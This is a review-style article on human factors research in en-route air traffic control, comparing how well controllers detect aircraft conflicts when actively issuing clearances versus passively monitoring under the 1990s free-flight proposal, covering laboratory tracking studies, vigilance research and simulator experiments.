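# Passive monitoring versus active control in air traffic conflict detection experiments

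## En-route control, conflicts and the free-flight proposal of 1995

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by predicting which ones will come too close and giving the pilots new instructions in time. In the 1990s, US airlines and aviation officials proposed handing much of that job to the pilots. Controllers would watch the traffic and step in only when something went wrong. The proposal assumed that controllers who no longer direct aircraft would still notice trouble soon enough. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines and procedures, tested that assumption in simulators. Some had the same controllers direct traffic in one session and only watch it in another. In an experiment Metzger and Parasuraman published in 2001, controllers took longer to detect conflicts in heavy traffic when they only watched.

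### The work of one sector

En-route controllers handle aircraft at high altitude, between the busy areas around airports. In the United States they work in Air Route Traffic Control Centers. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, which are smaller where traffic is denser. The controller of a sector is responsible for every aircraft in it.

The controller's main tool is a radar display, which shows each aircraft as a symbol moving over a map. A data block beside each symbol shows the aircraft's call sign, altitude and speed. A rack next to the display holds flight progress strips, printed slips that show each flight's planned route and on which the controller writes changes. Koenig (1996), in *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study*, described simulations in which controllers did about as well without the strips, which many controllers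 consider indispensable. Controllers without strips looked at the radar more, called up more flight plans on the screen and took longer to grant pilots' requests.

Aircraft enter and leave a sector by a handoff. Claudatos (2018), in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, describes how the controller giving up the aircraft offers it to the next controller, who accepts it. The pilot gets a new radio frequency and calls in on it. From then on, the receiving controller can issue clearances, which are instructions or permissions such as a new altitude or heading. Pilots must follow them. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, describe the system of the time as one in which pilots could change heading, altitude or route only with the controller's approval or in an emergency.

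An en-route controller's first priority is to keep aircraft separated. Two en-route aircraft lose separation when they are both less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. One airliner can therefore legally pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. A conflict is a loss of separation that is predicted to happen if nobody acts.

To spot a conflict, a controller has to look several minutes ahead. In the Florida sector that Endsley, Mogford and colleagues simulated for *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (1997), southbound flights to Miami and Fort Lauderdale generally arrive at their final altitude. Departures from Orlando call in at about 18,000 feet, still climbing, and need the controller's clearance to climb to their final altitude. Before giving it, the controller has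 to judge whether a southbound flight will be in the way. Rules of thumb narrow the search (eastbound traffic takes odd-numbered altitudes and westbound traffic even ones), but tracks still cross and aircraft still climb and descend through one another's levels.

Controllers scan the display continuously for such pairs. They remember the traffic as patterns and relationships, much as a strong chess player remembers a position, and they call this "the picture". Researchers call it situation awareness, or knowing what is in the airspace, what it means and what will happen next. *Monitoring* (2022), from CANSO, the trade body of air navigation providers, describes control as still relying heavily on the controller's own interventions.

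### What RTCA proposed

Airlines had lobbied for more direct routes and fewer delays since the government deregulated them in 1978. By the early 1990s, several carriers and their trade association were asking for a new approach they called "free flight", according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) workshop report *Advancing Free Flight Through Human Factors* (1995). The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists three airline complaints: airways rarely ran straight between two cities, controllers' procedures delayed or blocked safe route changes, and radar located aircraft so coarsely that they had to fly far apart. It adds that satellite navigation promised far greater precision than radar.

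The FAA worked out the concept with the industry through RTCA, a non-profit advisory body originally called the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics. An RTCA committee defined free flight, and a task force then planned how to implement it in RTCA's *Task Force 3 Final Report on Free Flight Implementation* (1995). Under the definition, aircraft operators would have "freedom to select their path and speed in real time" while still flying under instrument flight rules, under which controllers separate traffic. Controllers could restrict operators only to keep aircraft separated or out of reserved airspace, to avoid overfilling an airport, or to ensure safety of flight, and any restriction had to be no wider or longer than the problem required.

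The FAA brochure *Free Flight* describes a way to keep aircraft apart using two zones around each one. The inner zone, called the protected zone, must never meet another aircraft's protected zone. Both aircraft can manoeuvre as they like until their larger alert zones touch, when a pilot or a controller decides whether either aircraft has to change course. Ramon Lopez, covering the task force for *Flight International*, wrote that controllers would still have flight plans to help them manage the flow of traffic but would no longer use them as the basis for separation, and would intervene only to prevent accidents.

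That was the most extreme part of the plan, and people used "free flight" to mean different things. The National Research Council distinguishes two kinds. In strategic free flight, pilots and airlines choose their routes without constraint from air traffic control. In tactical free flight, pilots also change course without a controller's instructions, including to avoid other aircraft. Only the tactical version amounts to self-separation. In *National Airspace System* (1998), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, counted 44 recommendations in the plan, to be phased in over years, and reported that controllers would keep the ultimate authority over decisions. Willems and Truitt, whose monitoring condition imitated an advanced stage of free flight, expected real programmes to put controllers somewhere between that condition and ordinary control, so an experiment with a purely passive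 controller tests the extreme case.

Even a controller who keeps final authority has an awkward job, which Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call management by exception. The controller leaves the aircraft alone until they fail to cope. Stepping in early means taking back authority with little evidence to justify it and losing some of the capacity that free flight was supposed to create, but waiting for better evidence may mean taking over when the situation is already deteriorating. A controller who notices the problem late has less choice about when to intervene, which is why the timing of detection is so important in the experiments.

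### Three changes in one

In active control, the controller detects conflicts and resolves them by issuing clearances. In passive monitoring, the controller watches traffic and reports conflicts but issues no clearances. Moving a controller from one role to the other tends to change three things at once: whether the controller acts, whether the controller knows what the pilots intend to do, and who has authority over the aircraft.

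A controller who turns an aircraft has chosen the turn, spoken the instruction, heard the pilot repeat it and perhaps marked a strip, while one who only watches the aircraft turn has done none of this. The concern is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people respond more slowly or less well when they must take over a task they have not been performing.

Controllers today know where an aircraft is going largely because a controller approved its route. Endsley and colleagues point out that if pilots can turn without notice, the controller may be unable to tell a deliberate deviation from a problem the pilot has not noticed, or to know whether the pilot is aware of a developing conflict. For example, when an aircraft is climbing towards another's altitude, the controller cannot tell from the radar display whether it will level off in time unless someone has announced what the pilot intends.

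The National Research Council considers arrangements that give pilots different degrees of authority. The most cautious is close to existing practice, in which pilots request manoeuvres and controllers approve them, but this would happen far more often. In a looser arrangement, pilots announce a manoeuvre and carry it out unless the controller vetoes it. In the loosest, pilots manoeuvre as they choose and the controller is a passive monitor until danger develops.

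An experimenter can test the effect of information about pilots' intentions separately from the effect of the right to intervene. Endsley and colleagues varied the information by having pilots announce their deviations in one condition but not in another, and let the controller overrule unsafe deviations in both. An experimenter could also do the reverse and give controllers complete and reliable flight plans but forbid them to issue clearances. If detection suffered when pilots did not announce their deviations, a radio call or a better display might repair it. If it suffered when controllers could not issue clearances, more information about intentions would probably not help, because they already had it. A study that changes everything at once can show that the new role as a whole is worse, but not which remedy to try.

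### Scoring detection

The simplest measures are counts of hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a conflict the controller reports before separation is lost, a miss is one the controller does not report in time, and a false alarm is a report about two aircraft that would have stayed apart. False alarms matter because a controller could catch every conflict by reporting every pair that looks remotely suspicious.

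Counts ignore how much time remains to do something about the conflict. Advance notification time captures that:

advance notification time = time of loss of separation − time of the controller's report

Suppose two aircraft fly head-on at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, and start 85 nautical miles apart. They close at 16 miles a minute, so they reach the 5-mile limit after 80 ÷ 16 = 5 minutes, or 300 seconds. A controller who reports the conflict 120 seconds into the run scores 300 − 120 = 180 seconds, and higher scores are better. A controller who reports it after 240 seconds scores 60, and by then the aircraft are only 21 miles apart.

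The way misses are scored can change what an average warning time means. Claudatos gave each miss a score of 0, so a controller who reports four conflicts 200 seconds ahead and misses one averages 160 seconds, the same as a controller who reports all five 160 seconds ahead. The average should therefore be reported with the hit rate. The moment of reporting is also partly a choice, since a controller may notice a pair of aircraft early and watch it until the conflict is certain. Under active control, a successful clearance prevents the loss of separation from which warning time is measured, so the experimenter has to work out when that loss would have occurred without the clearance.

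### Scoring awareness and workload

Experimenters also want to know whether a controller has the picture when no conflict is due. Their two main methods are based on different ideas of what having the picture means.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) stops the simulation without warning and blanks the display, so controllers must answer questions from memory. In the version that Endsley and colleagues used, controllers received a map showing only the sector boundaries and navigation points, marked where they thought the aircraft were, and then answered questions about them. Some questions covered facts such as altitude and heading. Others tested understanding and prediction, such as whether an aircraft was conforming to its clearance or which sector it would enter next. Answers are scored for accuracy.

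In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the traffic keeps running and the display stays in view while the controller answers questions. An experimenter calls the controller's position by telephone and asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher or which will reach a certain point first. The main measure is the time taken to answer. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, defend this method by arguing that awareness can consist of knowing where to find a fact without memorising it. A controller doesn't need to memorise a call sign printed on the screen, for instance.

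In simulations with twelve controller-instructors, better answers to questions about the future were associated with fewer control actions left undone at the end of a run, while better answers about the present were associated with more. A controller can apparently know the current traffic very well and still be falling behind, so a single awareness score may hide the part of awareness that conflict detection depends on.

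SPAM's weakness for comparing the two roles is that a slow answer may come from a controller who has lost track of the traffic or from one who is busy. Durso and colleagues started the clock only after the controller had picked up the telephone, which removes some of the ambiguity but probably not all of it. Jones and Endsley (2004), in *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, found that scores on questions asked during live operations correlated only weakly with SAGAT scores and also correlated with workload.

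Workload here means the mental effort a task demands, as distinct from traffic load, the amount of traffic. The two usually rise together, but controllers adapt. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) cites research from 1971 in which controllers responded to an unexpected increase in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. It also warns about underload, since controllers have made errors in light and moderate traffic too, so a monitoring role that lowers workload is not automatically safer.

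Two workload rating scales recur in this literature. Controllers fill in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) after a run, rating its mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) collects ratings during the run. In Willems and Truitt's version, a tone sounded every five minutes and the controller had 20 seconds to press a number from 1 to 10. If the controller didn't answer, the software entered a 10, because a controller too busy to respond was assumed to be heavily loaded. This assumption is sensible for a controller handling twenty aircraft, but less clearly so for one who is only monitoring and may miss the tone because their attention has drifted.

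Secondary tasks measure workload without asking for the person's opinion. The experimenter adds a less important job, such as watching a gauge, and takes poor performance on it as a sign that the main task has used up the person's spare capacity. Routine duties can serve the same purpose. If a controller accepts handoffs more slowly when conflicts are present, the conflicts are probably taking up the controller's attention.

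## Laboratory evidence on controlling and watching, 1969 to 1997

Researchers were comparing people who control a system with people who only watch it long before anyone proposed free flight. Their usual test was manual tracking, in which a participant moves a stick to keep a cursor on a target. Partway through, the experimenter changes how the cursor responds to the stick, and the participant has to notice the change. To test people who only watch, the experimenter has an autopilot do the steering and introduces the same kind of change.

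### Steering a cursor or watching an autopilot

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, found only two earlier studies that directly compared controlling with watching, and the results of those two conflicted. In Young's 1969 study, participants had to detect sudden changes in gain (how strongly the cursor responds to a given push) or in order (for example, whether the stick sets the cursor's speed or its acceleration). Those who watched took two to five times as long to notice the changes as those who steered.

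Ephrath found the opposite in a simulated landing. The aircraft could deviate from its path in pitch (nose up or down) or in yaw (nose left or right), and either the participant or an autopilot flew each axis. Participants missed fewer failures and noticed failures sooner on an axis the autopilot was flying. Ephrath attributed this largely to the workload of flying.

The experiments differed in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Young's participants handled one axis, while Ephrath's handled two and a secondary task, which made steering harder. The watchers also saw different things. Young's watched a display steered by another person, who adapted to the changes and so made them harder to see. Similarly, a driver correcting for a car that pulls to the left feels the extra force on the wheel, while a passenger looking at the road sees the car going straight. Ephrath's autopilot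 did not adapt, so the deviation stayed visible. Young's watchers were therefore probably slower partly because they had less to see.

Wickens and Kessel tested the workload explanation with five participants, each of whom both steered and watched. On some runs the participants also had a second tracking task, at one of two levels of difficulty. When they steered, they noticed changes faster but slightly less accurately than when they watched. The second task made detection worse in both roles, but the harder version made it no worse than the easier one. The added load did not reverse the result in favour of watching. Later authors usually cite the journal version of this study, published in 1979.

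Comparing steering with watching in five people who do both is weak evidence, because they can use what they learn from steering when they watch. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore divided 18 students into three groups. The first steered for three days and then watched for three, the second did the reverse, and the third watched throughout. About five times in each 150-second run, the cursor's response changed to something close to pure acceleration control, which is harder to keep steady. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. If they didn't respond within six seconds, the experimenters counted a miss and the system went back to normal.

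They combined speed and accuracy in one score:

score = 10 × A − detection time in seconds

Here A is a measure of accuracy that accounts for false alarms and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A participant who guesses after five seconds scores 0, and one who detects everything instantly scores 10. Increasing A by 0.1 raises the score as much as responding one second faster.

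The students who steered were faster and more accurate than those who watched, and the gap in the combined score was roughly five times as large as in the earlier experiment. The watchers did about as well as the earlier watchers had, so the gap grew because the students who steered did better. Kessel and Wickens suspected that the earlier participants, who had also spent time watching, had picked up a habit of relying on the screen and kept it when they steered.

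The most useful result for free flight came when the students switched roles. Students who had steered for three days were better at watching than students who were watching for the first time. Three days of watching gave no such benefit, so familiarity with the laboratory is an unlikely explanation. Students who had watched first had a small advantage on their first day of steering, but it was not statistically reliable and had disappeared by the second day. Kessel and Wickens reported this one-way transfer in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (*Human Factors*, 1982).

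These are good experiments, but they test a task in which everything happens within a few seconds. An air traffic conflict develops over minutes among a dozen or more aircraft, and nobody on the ground steers the aircraft with a stick. Whether the result applies to air traffic control depends on why steering helped.

### What acting adds

Wickens and Kessel argue that detecting a failure requires an idea of how the system normally behaves and information about how it is behaving now. Steering the system could improve both.

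A person who steers knows exactly what input they gave and can compare it with the system's output. This should give them a more precise internal model, or mental picture of how the system responds, so they can notice smaller departures from normal. They can also test a suspicion by nudging the stick. A person who only watches sees the output and, at best, a less exact version of the input, so they cannot easily tell a correction by the autopilot from an outside disturbance.

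People who steer also get information from the feel of their own hand movements. In analyzing their first experiment, Wickens and Kessel attributed most of the advantage of steering to this feel. They had theoretical reservations, because people are less sensitive to feel than to sight, particularly when the two disagree. The two do disagree once someone has adapted successfully to a change, because the cursor looks normal while the hand is doing something new.

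However, the feel of movement cannot explain the transfer between roles, because the students who went from steering to watching no longer had any movements to feel. A better internal model, carried over from steering, is the obvious alternative. But among students who had switched roles, those now steering still did better than those now watching, so the model is probably not the whole explanation either.

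The two mechanisms have different implications for air traffic control. Controllers get feedback through the radio and the radar display, both of which can remain available to a monitor, so any advantage of active control that depends on feel should mostly disappear. People who learned the job by doing it should keep the advantage of an internal model for a while. An experiment with experienced controllers might therefore find that they perform only slightly worse when monitoring, while a later generation that had only ever monitored would do much worse.

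Workload could counteract both mechanisms. On Ephrath's account, a controller with no clearances to issue has more attention to spare and should detect conflicts better, especially in heavy traffic. But *The Effect of Active and Passive Control* (Rantanen, 1993) cites a 1971 study in which Krol concluded that controllers find their workload lighter when they control an aircraft than when they only monitor its track. A controller who is monitoring has not chosen the aircraft's heading or altitude, and so has to keep checking them.

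### Remembering one's own actions

Memory research gives another reason to expect people to do worse when they only watch. In 1978 Slamecka and Graf showed that people remember words better when they produce them from a cue than when they read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Later experiments by Koriat, Ben-Zur and Nussbaum, which Rantanen describes, extended the idea to actions. People remembered instructions better when they expected to carry them out, even if the experimenters then only asked them to recall the instructions. Planning to act may therefore help memory even without the movement itself.

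The British psychologist V. D. Hopkin applied a similar argument to controllers in the late 1980s. According to Koenig, Hopkin argued that controllers who mark a flight strip, or slide it out of line as a reminder, remember the reason partly because they did it themselves. If software did it for them, they would still see the reminder but might not remember the reason for it. Controllers keep track of far more than the two or three changing items that people manage in laboratory tests, and Neville Moray had suggested a related explanation, that by handling the flights they in a sense generate the information they have to remember.

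If this is right, a passive monitor should be worse off almost immediately, even without boredom. The loss should be greatest for things the controller would otherwise have decided, such as an aircraft's assigned altitude.

Rantanen tested the idea with 21 students on an air traffic control course at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. They worked radar approach control, which handles traffic near an airport, in two simulations with 19 aircraft each. In the manual session, they directed arrivals to the runway and departures to their exit points. In the automated session, the aircraft followed published routes that kept them apart and the students watched for deviations, although they still cleared arrivals for the approach and handed aircraft over to other controllers. After about 20 minutes, Rantanen paused the simulation and had the students turn away from the radar. They plotted the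 aircraft and their details on a map from memory, then predicted what the situation would be two minutes later.

| Percentage correct | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, within 10 degrees | 20.37 | 9.50 |
| Position, altitude, heading and airspeed combined | 37.27 | 31.13 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Position, altitude and airspeed taken separately showed no reliable difference. Neither did the predictions, where Rantanen had most hoped to find one, since a controller's picture is useful mainly for anticipating what comes next. Four professional controllers in a pilot study showed no reliable difference on any measure, but four people are too few to support a conclusion.

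The heading result fits the memory argument quite well, since students in the manual session had chosen many of the headings themselves. But they had also given the climb and descent instructions, and their memory for altitude was no better. The altitudes aircraft had been cleared to would have made the fairest test. Rantanen asked for them but could not score the answers, because the people playing the pilots had not written down the correct ones.

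Rantanen acknowledged other weaknesses. About ten aircraft were on the display when the simulation stopped, the students left many answers blank, and scores were so low that they could have hidden a real difference. Most students also rated the two sessions as equally demanding. The automated procedures were new to them, which may have kept them more alert than months of routine monitoring would. He concluded that the results tended to support his hypothesis but were not enough to accept or reject it. That seems right, so the thesis is weak evidence for a general loss of memory among passive controllers.

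### Attention over a long watch

People who look for rare events detect fewer of them, or detect them more slowly, as the watch goes on. The National Research Council calls this the vigilance decrement and reports that most of it typically appears within half an hour. Performance in passive monitoring would therefore decline over time, and a rest could restore it. Watching is also tiring. In laboratory vigilance tasks, people rate the mental workload as high even though they find the work boring.

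Thackray and Touchstone ran the early test closest to air traffic control in 1989. University students spent two hours watching 16 aircraft on a console that closely resembled a controller's workstation. The aircraft flew in both directions along two diagonal paths that never crossed. The students had nine events to report every half hour. In three, an aircraft's altitude changed to "XXX", as it would if its transponder (the device that transmits its altitude) had failed. In the other six, two aircraft were at the same altitude on the same path, either approaching each other or moving apart.

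The students caught every transponder failure, in about 9 seconds on average, and slowed down little over the session. The altitude matches were harder, because students had to compare data blocks and remember what they showed. They missed about 4% of these in the first hour and 13% in the second, or roughly one more missed event per student. The time they took to detect the rest rose from about 19 seconds to about 28.

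The decline looks like the problem that free flight would create, but nobody in the experiment was controlling traffic, so the results cannot show whether active control would have prevented it. The National Research Council considers arguments both ways: extra duties might use up the attention that detection needs, or they might keep a controller from getting bored. In addition, the participants were students, and the events came much more often than real conflicts do.

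Experienced operators' performance seems to decline less over time. Pigeau and colleagues studied 16 surveillance operators of the North American air defence command, who worked at their normal consoles and looked for simulated aircraft mixed in with real ones. The operators became slower over time only when the aircraft had no transponder, the sector was one of the sizes tested, and the shift was at night. By 1997, the National Research Council had found no evidence that air traffic controllers' performance declined significantly within their normal limit of two hours at a position.

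Error records do not show a steady decline in performance either. In one Canadian analysis of 265 irregularities, about 40% happened in the first 30 minutes after a controller took over a position, and 70% in the first hour. If errors were spread evenly over a full two-hour turn, only 25% would fall in the first half hour. These figures do not prove that controllers get safer with time, because controllers who leave a position early inflate the early figures, and traffic varies. They do suggest that taking over a position carries its own risks, and a monitor who has to step in would face similar risks.

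Research since then has concentrated on detecting declining vigilance from bodily signals. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 studies, about two-thirds of which used professional controllers. Twenty-six found physiological signals that changed with vigilance or time on task. In brain recordings, for instance, power in the slower theta and alpha rhythms tends to rise as vigilance declines. Heart measures were less consistent, and one study found changes opposite to those usually reported outside aviation.

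That is reasonable evidence that something happens to controllers during long sessions, but much weaker evidence about how many conflicts they would miss as a result. Aich and colleagues aimed to compare ways of measuring and predicting the decline, and largely assumed that it exists. Most of the studies they reviewed were small and took place in simulators, and the studies varied too much for their results to be pooled. None tested a predictive model both on controllers it had not been trained on and in live operations. The evidence for vigilance decline in air traffic control is therefore broader than it was in 1997, but nobody can yet use it to estimate how many more conflicts controllers would miss after an hour of monitoring.

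### Falling out of the loop

By the mid-1990s, researchers had begun to apply these ideas to automation failures. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then took the system away. People who had been relying on heavier automation were slower to decide for themselves and had poorer situation awareness. This loss, the usual form of the out-of-the-loop problem, was smaller when people had made more of the decision themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

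In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) studied 20 working controllers at the Atlanta center. They used an FAA system that replayed recorded radar data together with the radio conversations, and re-created the ten minutes before each of 14 operational errors, which are cases where a controller lets aircraft get closer than the rules allow. Every controller watched errors from sectors they were qualified to work. The replay stopped two minutes before the error and again when it occurred, and each time the controllers answered a version of the SAGAT questions.

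There were about 13 aircraft on average, and controllers recalled two-thirds of them. For those aircraft, they gave the correct altitude 60% of the time, the correct heading 48% and the correct speed 28%. They identified only 23% of the aircraft that had not yet completed a clearance. Most of these scores worsened as the number of aircraft increased.

Separation was the exception, as controllers named 86% of the pairs that had lost separation or were about to, and this score did not fall as traffic increased. Apparently they let other details go to keep track of the most important one. But in ten of the 14 cases, none of the four controllers watching had named the pair by two minutes before separation was lost. By the time it was lost, all four had named the pair in only six cases.

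Endsley and Rodgers had no group controlling the same traffic, so to judge how much of this came from watching, they compared their results with a 1991 simulation by Mogford and Tansley. Trainees who were actively controlling in that study recalled 82% of headings, 73% of altitudes and 53% of speeds, all well above the figures for the Atlanta controllers, even though the trainees had less experience. But the traffic and the procedure were different, and Endsley and Rodgers had deliberately kept a set of errors with many more aircraft than usual for Atlanta. The comparison therefore supports little more than further investigation, which is how they treated it.

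Using errors as the test material also creates a problem, because every replay showed traffic in which an active controller had already failed. Investigators had recorded whether the controller knew the error was happening in 12 of the 14 cases, and in eight of those the controller did not know. On average, more than 80% of the passive viewers named the pair once separation was lost. This doesn't show that watching is better than controlling, since the researchers chose the cases for their bad outcomes and asked the viewers directly about separation. Some of the faulty clearances may also have come in the last two minutes, after the first stop. Still, any use of the replays as evidence that passive controllers miss errors should take into account how often the active controllers had missed them.

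### When less interaction did no harm

If acting on traffic helps controllers keep it in mind, taking away some of those actions should make them remember it less well. Vortac, Albright and colleagues could easily test this because controllers spend a good deal of time writing on flight progress strips and rearranging them, which Hopkin thought helped them remember.

In a 1993 study by Vortac and colleagues, instructors from the FAA's academy controlled a fictitious airspace, and some did not have to mark their strips. Koenig reports that these instructors responded to requests sooner and granted more of them to aircraft that had not yet entered the airspace. They also seemed better at anticipating what they would have to do next.

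In the simulations that Koenig described, the researchers then took the strips away completely, and 20 controllers at the Atlanta center did about as well without them. Each controller worked one 25-minute scenario with strips and another with only a blank notepad. Without strips, the controllers' time on the radar display rose from about 14 minutes to 19, and their average time to grant a pilot's request rose from 24 seconds to 35.

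In each condition, an expert observer judged that 15 of the 20 controllers maintained awareness satisfactorily and that one controller failed to ensure separation. The software alert for an imminent loss of separation went off 1.4 times per scenario without strips and 1.3 times with them. The controllers' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between conditions, and 11 of the 20 preferred the notepad.

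A study with 20 people and a three-point rating scale could easily miss a modest loss of awareness, and nobody measured how early the controllers spotted conflicts. But the results are evidence against the claim that all physical involvement helps. Writing and sorting take time and attention, and the controllers seem to have spent at least some of what they saved on watching the traffic.

These findings are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about decisions. With or without strips, the controllers at Atlanta still worked out what each aircraft should do and told the pilot to do it. If Koriat and colleagues were right that planning an action makes it memorable, controllers working without strips had kept the planning and lost only the paperwork. Free flight would have taken away the clearances as well.

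## Simulations of free flight without a direct comparison of roles, 1997 to 2002

Between 1997 and 2002, several research groups tested controllers in simulations of free flight, varying the routes, the pilots' freedom to change course, the amount of traffic and the displays. In most of these simulations, controllers either separated aircraft in every condition or had no power to issue clearances in any condition. To isolate the effect of passivity, the researchers would have needed to give the same controllers the same traffic both with and without that power.

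### Four sets of rules in one Florida sector

Endsley and colleagues brought ten controllers from the Jacksonville center to an FAA laboratory, where each worked a simulated Jacksonville sector under four sets of rules.

| Condition | Routes | How a pilot changed heading or altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Normal airways | Asked the controller first |
| Direct routes | Mostly straight lines | Asked the controller first |
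| Announced deviations | Mostly straight lines | Told the controller while starting the change |
| Unannounced deviations | Mostly straight lines | Started the change and explained it only if the controller asked |

Each condition differs from the one above it in a single respect, so the design can separate the effects of the loss of the airways, the loss of the controller's right to approve deviations, and the pilots' silence. The controller could still overrule a pilot in every condition.

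To make the direct routes, the researchers deleted the intermediate points from the flight plans. Where a straight line would have missed the sector, they changed the airports, so a flight from Nashville to Miami became one from Indianapolis to Fort Lauderdale. Every scenario had two moving storms and an area of turbulence, which gave the people playing the pilots reasons to deviate 13 to 18 times. In the unannounced condition, an aircraft would begin to climb, and the controller had to notice, ask the pilot about it and decide whether to stop it.

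Each controller practised for an hour in each condition and then did two test runs in it, for 80 runs in all. Aircraft lost separation 13 times. (Above 29,000 feet the rules then required 2,000 feet of vertical separation, rather than 1,000.) Seven of these operational errors happened in the 20 unannounced runs (0.35 per run) and six in the other 60 (0.10 per run).

That apparently large difference rests on very few events. Endsley and colleagues tested it by noting whether each controller had an error in each condition, and obtained p = .080. If the rules made no difference, errors would be spread at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, above the usual cut-off of 5%. They called the result a trend in one part of their report, but their statement elsewhere that they could draw no statistical conclusion is safer.

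Most of the simulator's other measures hardly changed between conditions. Controllers handled about as many flights in each condition, issued about as many altitude and heading changes, and talked to pilots about as often and for as long. They issued fewer speed changes without the airways, probably because controllers mainly use speed to separate aircraft following one another along the same route. A moderate drop in activity could go undetected in a sample of ten. Still, the controllers were clearly active, so inactivity is a poor explanation for whatever went wrong in the free-flight conditions.

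Supervisors from Jacksonville watched the controllers work and rated their overall performance lower in both conditions with free deviations than in the baseline. In the unannounced condition, they also rated strip marking and prioritizing lower, and thought controllers gave pilots less information. The controllers thought they had performed equally well in all conditions. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of .08), and neither was related to the number of separation losses. The supervisors presumably knew which rules were in force and were used to the existing ones, so their ratings are not strong evidence of worse control.

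Workload rose under free flight, which people often assume would reduce it. Scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire were higher in all three free-flight conditions than in the baseline. The controllers also reported working harder in the two conditions with free deviations. Ratings collected every five minutes during the runs were about 7% lower in the baseline, but that difference was not statistically significant.

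### What the controllers lost track of

The researchers froze each run four times to ask the SAGAT questions on situation awareness. Controllers placed fewer aircraft on the map when pilots could deviate freely than in the baseline. They were worse at naming the sector an aircraft would enter next in all three free-flight conditions. They also had more trouble identifying aircraft that weather was affecting or would soon affect, but only in the direct-route and unannounced conditions. Their knowledge of altitude, heading and speed did not change reliably.

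The report's summary lists three further losses, all about clearances: which ones aircraft had yet to complete, whether the right aircraft had received them correctly, and whether aircraft were following them. In the detailed results, the p-values for these are between .057 and .079, so they are trends at best. Controllers also had to name the pairs of aircraft that had lost separation or would lose it on their present courses. This question is the closest to conflict detection, and Endsley and colleagues reported no significant effect of free flight on it.

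Even the significant differences are probably less certain than they look. Ten controllers each did eight runs with four freezes per run, for a total of 320, and the reported tests appear to treat nearly every freeze as a separate observation. Answers from the same controller tend to be similar, so 320 freezes with ten people provide much less information than one freeze with each of 320 people.

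Endsley and colleagues offered two explanations, the out-of-the-loop problem and less predictable traffic under free flight, and thought that both probably applied. They considered lower predictability a simpler reason for workload rising and awareness falling together than either change causing the other. In their conclusions, they warned about controllers acting as "passive monitors", although the controllers in this study could still issue instructions in every condition.

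The direct-route condition supports the explanation based on predictability. Only the routes differed from the baseline, and pilots still asked permission for every deviation, yet workload rose and controllers did worse on several awareness questions. A controller who knows the airways can usually tell where an aircraft will leave the sector, but an aircraft on a direct route can leave in almost any direction. Its next sector is therefore harder to name, even for a controller who is paying full attention.

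During the experiment, some controllers began asking pilots about their intentions as they entered the sector, which partly helped. The controllers had only a few hours with each set of rules, so those with more experience of free flight might have been affected less. They also rated the unannounced condition as less realistic than the baseline or direct-route condition, and its novelty may have added to their difficulties.

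### Searching for conflicts without airways

Remington, Johnston and colleagues (2000), in *Visual Search in Complex Displays*, tested more directly whether unpredictable routes delay conflict detection, as might be expected if they reduce awareness. In four experiments, controllers searched traffic displays for conflicts. The traffic had fixed routes, altitude restrictions, both or neither. The researchers also varied the number of aircraft, the time remaining before the conflict and the angle at which the aircraft converged.

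Removing the fixed routes did virtually no harm to conflict detection, and in some cases controllers detected conflicts better without them. Removing the altitude restrictions had a small negative effect. Traffic volume and conflict geometry mattered much more, and the effects were consistent across all four experiments. Colour-coding the aircraft by altitude made detection substantially faster.

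These results count against a simple claim that controllers need airways to see conflicts, but they do not directly contradict the Jacksonville results. Besides searching visually for conflicts, a controller running a sector has to remember aircraft, deal with pilots' requests, and work out where flights will go after the next turn. Airways may help with these other tasks but add little to judging whether two aircraft are converging. Free flight had no reliable effect on the separation question in the Jacksonville experiment, which is consistent with this reading.

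When a rule keeps eastbound and westbound aircraft at different altitudes, a controller can quickly rule out conflicts between many crossing pairs. Dropping the rule leaves more pairs to check, which might explain why it did slight harm. Colour would help for the same reason, by letting controllers pick out aircraft at similar altitudes without reading every data block.

### Watching aircraft that separate themselves

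Duley, Masalonis and colleagues (2001), in *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight*, went further and took conflict resolution away from the controllers altogether. Later authors usually cite this experiment under the name of Scott Galster, one of its four authors. The controllers monitored a circular sector with a 50-mile radius in four 30-minute scenarios, two with a moderate load of 11 aircraft and two with a heavy load of 17. At each load, one scenario contained both conflicts and self-separating aircraft, and the other contained neither.

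In a self-separation event, one aircraft changed altitude or speed to avoid another. Neither manoeuvre changes the aircraft's direction, so it is less obvious on a radar display than a turn. When aircraft lost separation, a red circle appeared around each of them. According to Claudatos, the controllers said aloud which pairs they expected to conflict, accepted aircraft entering the sector and handed off those leaving it, but did not have to resolve conflicts.

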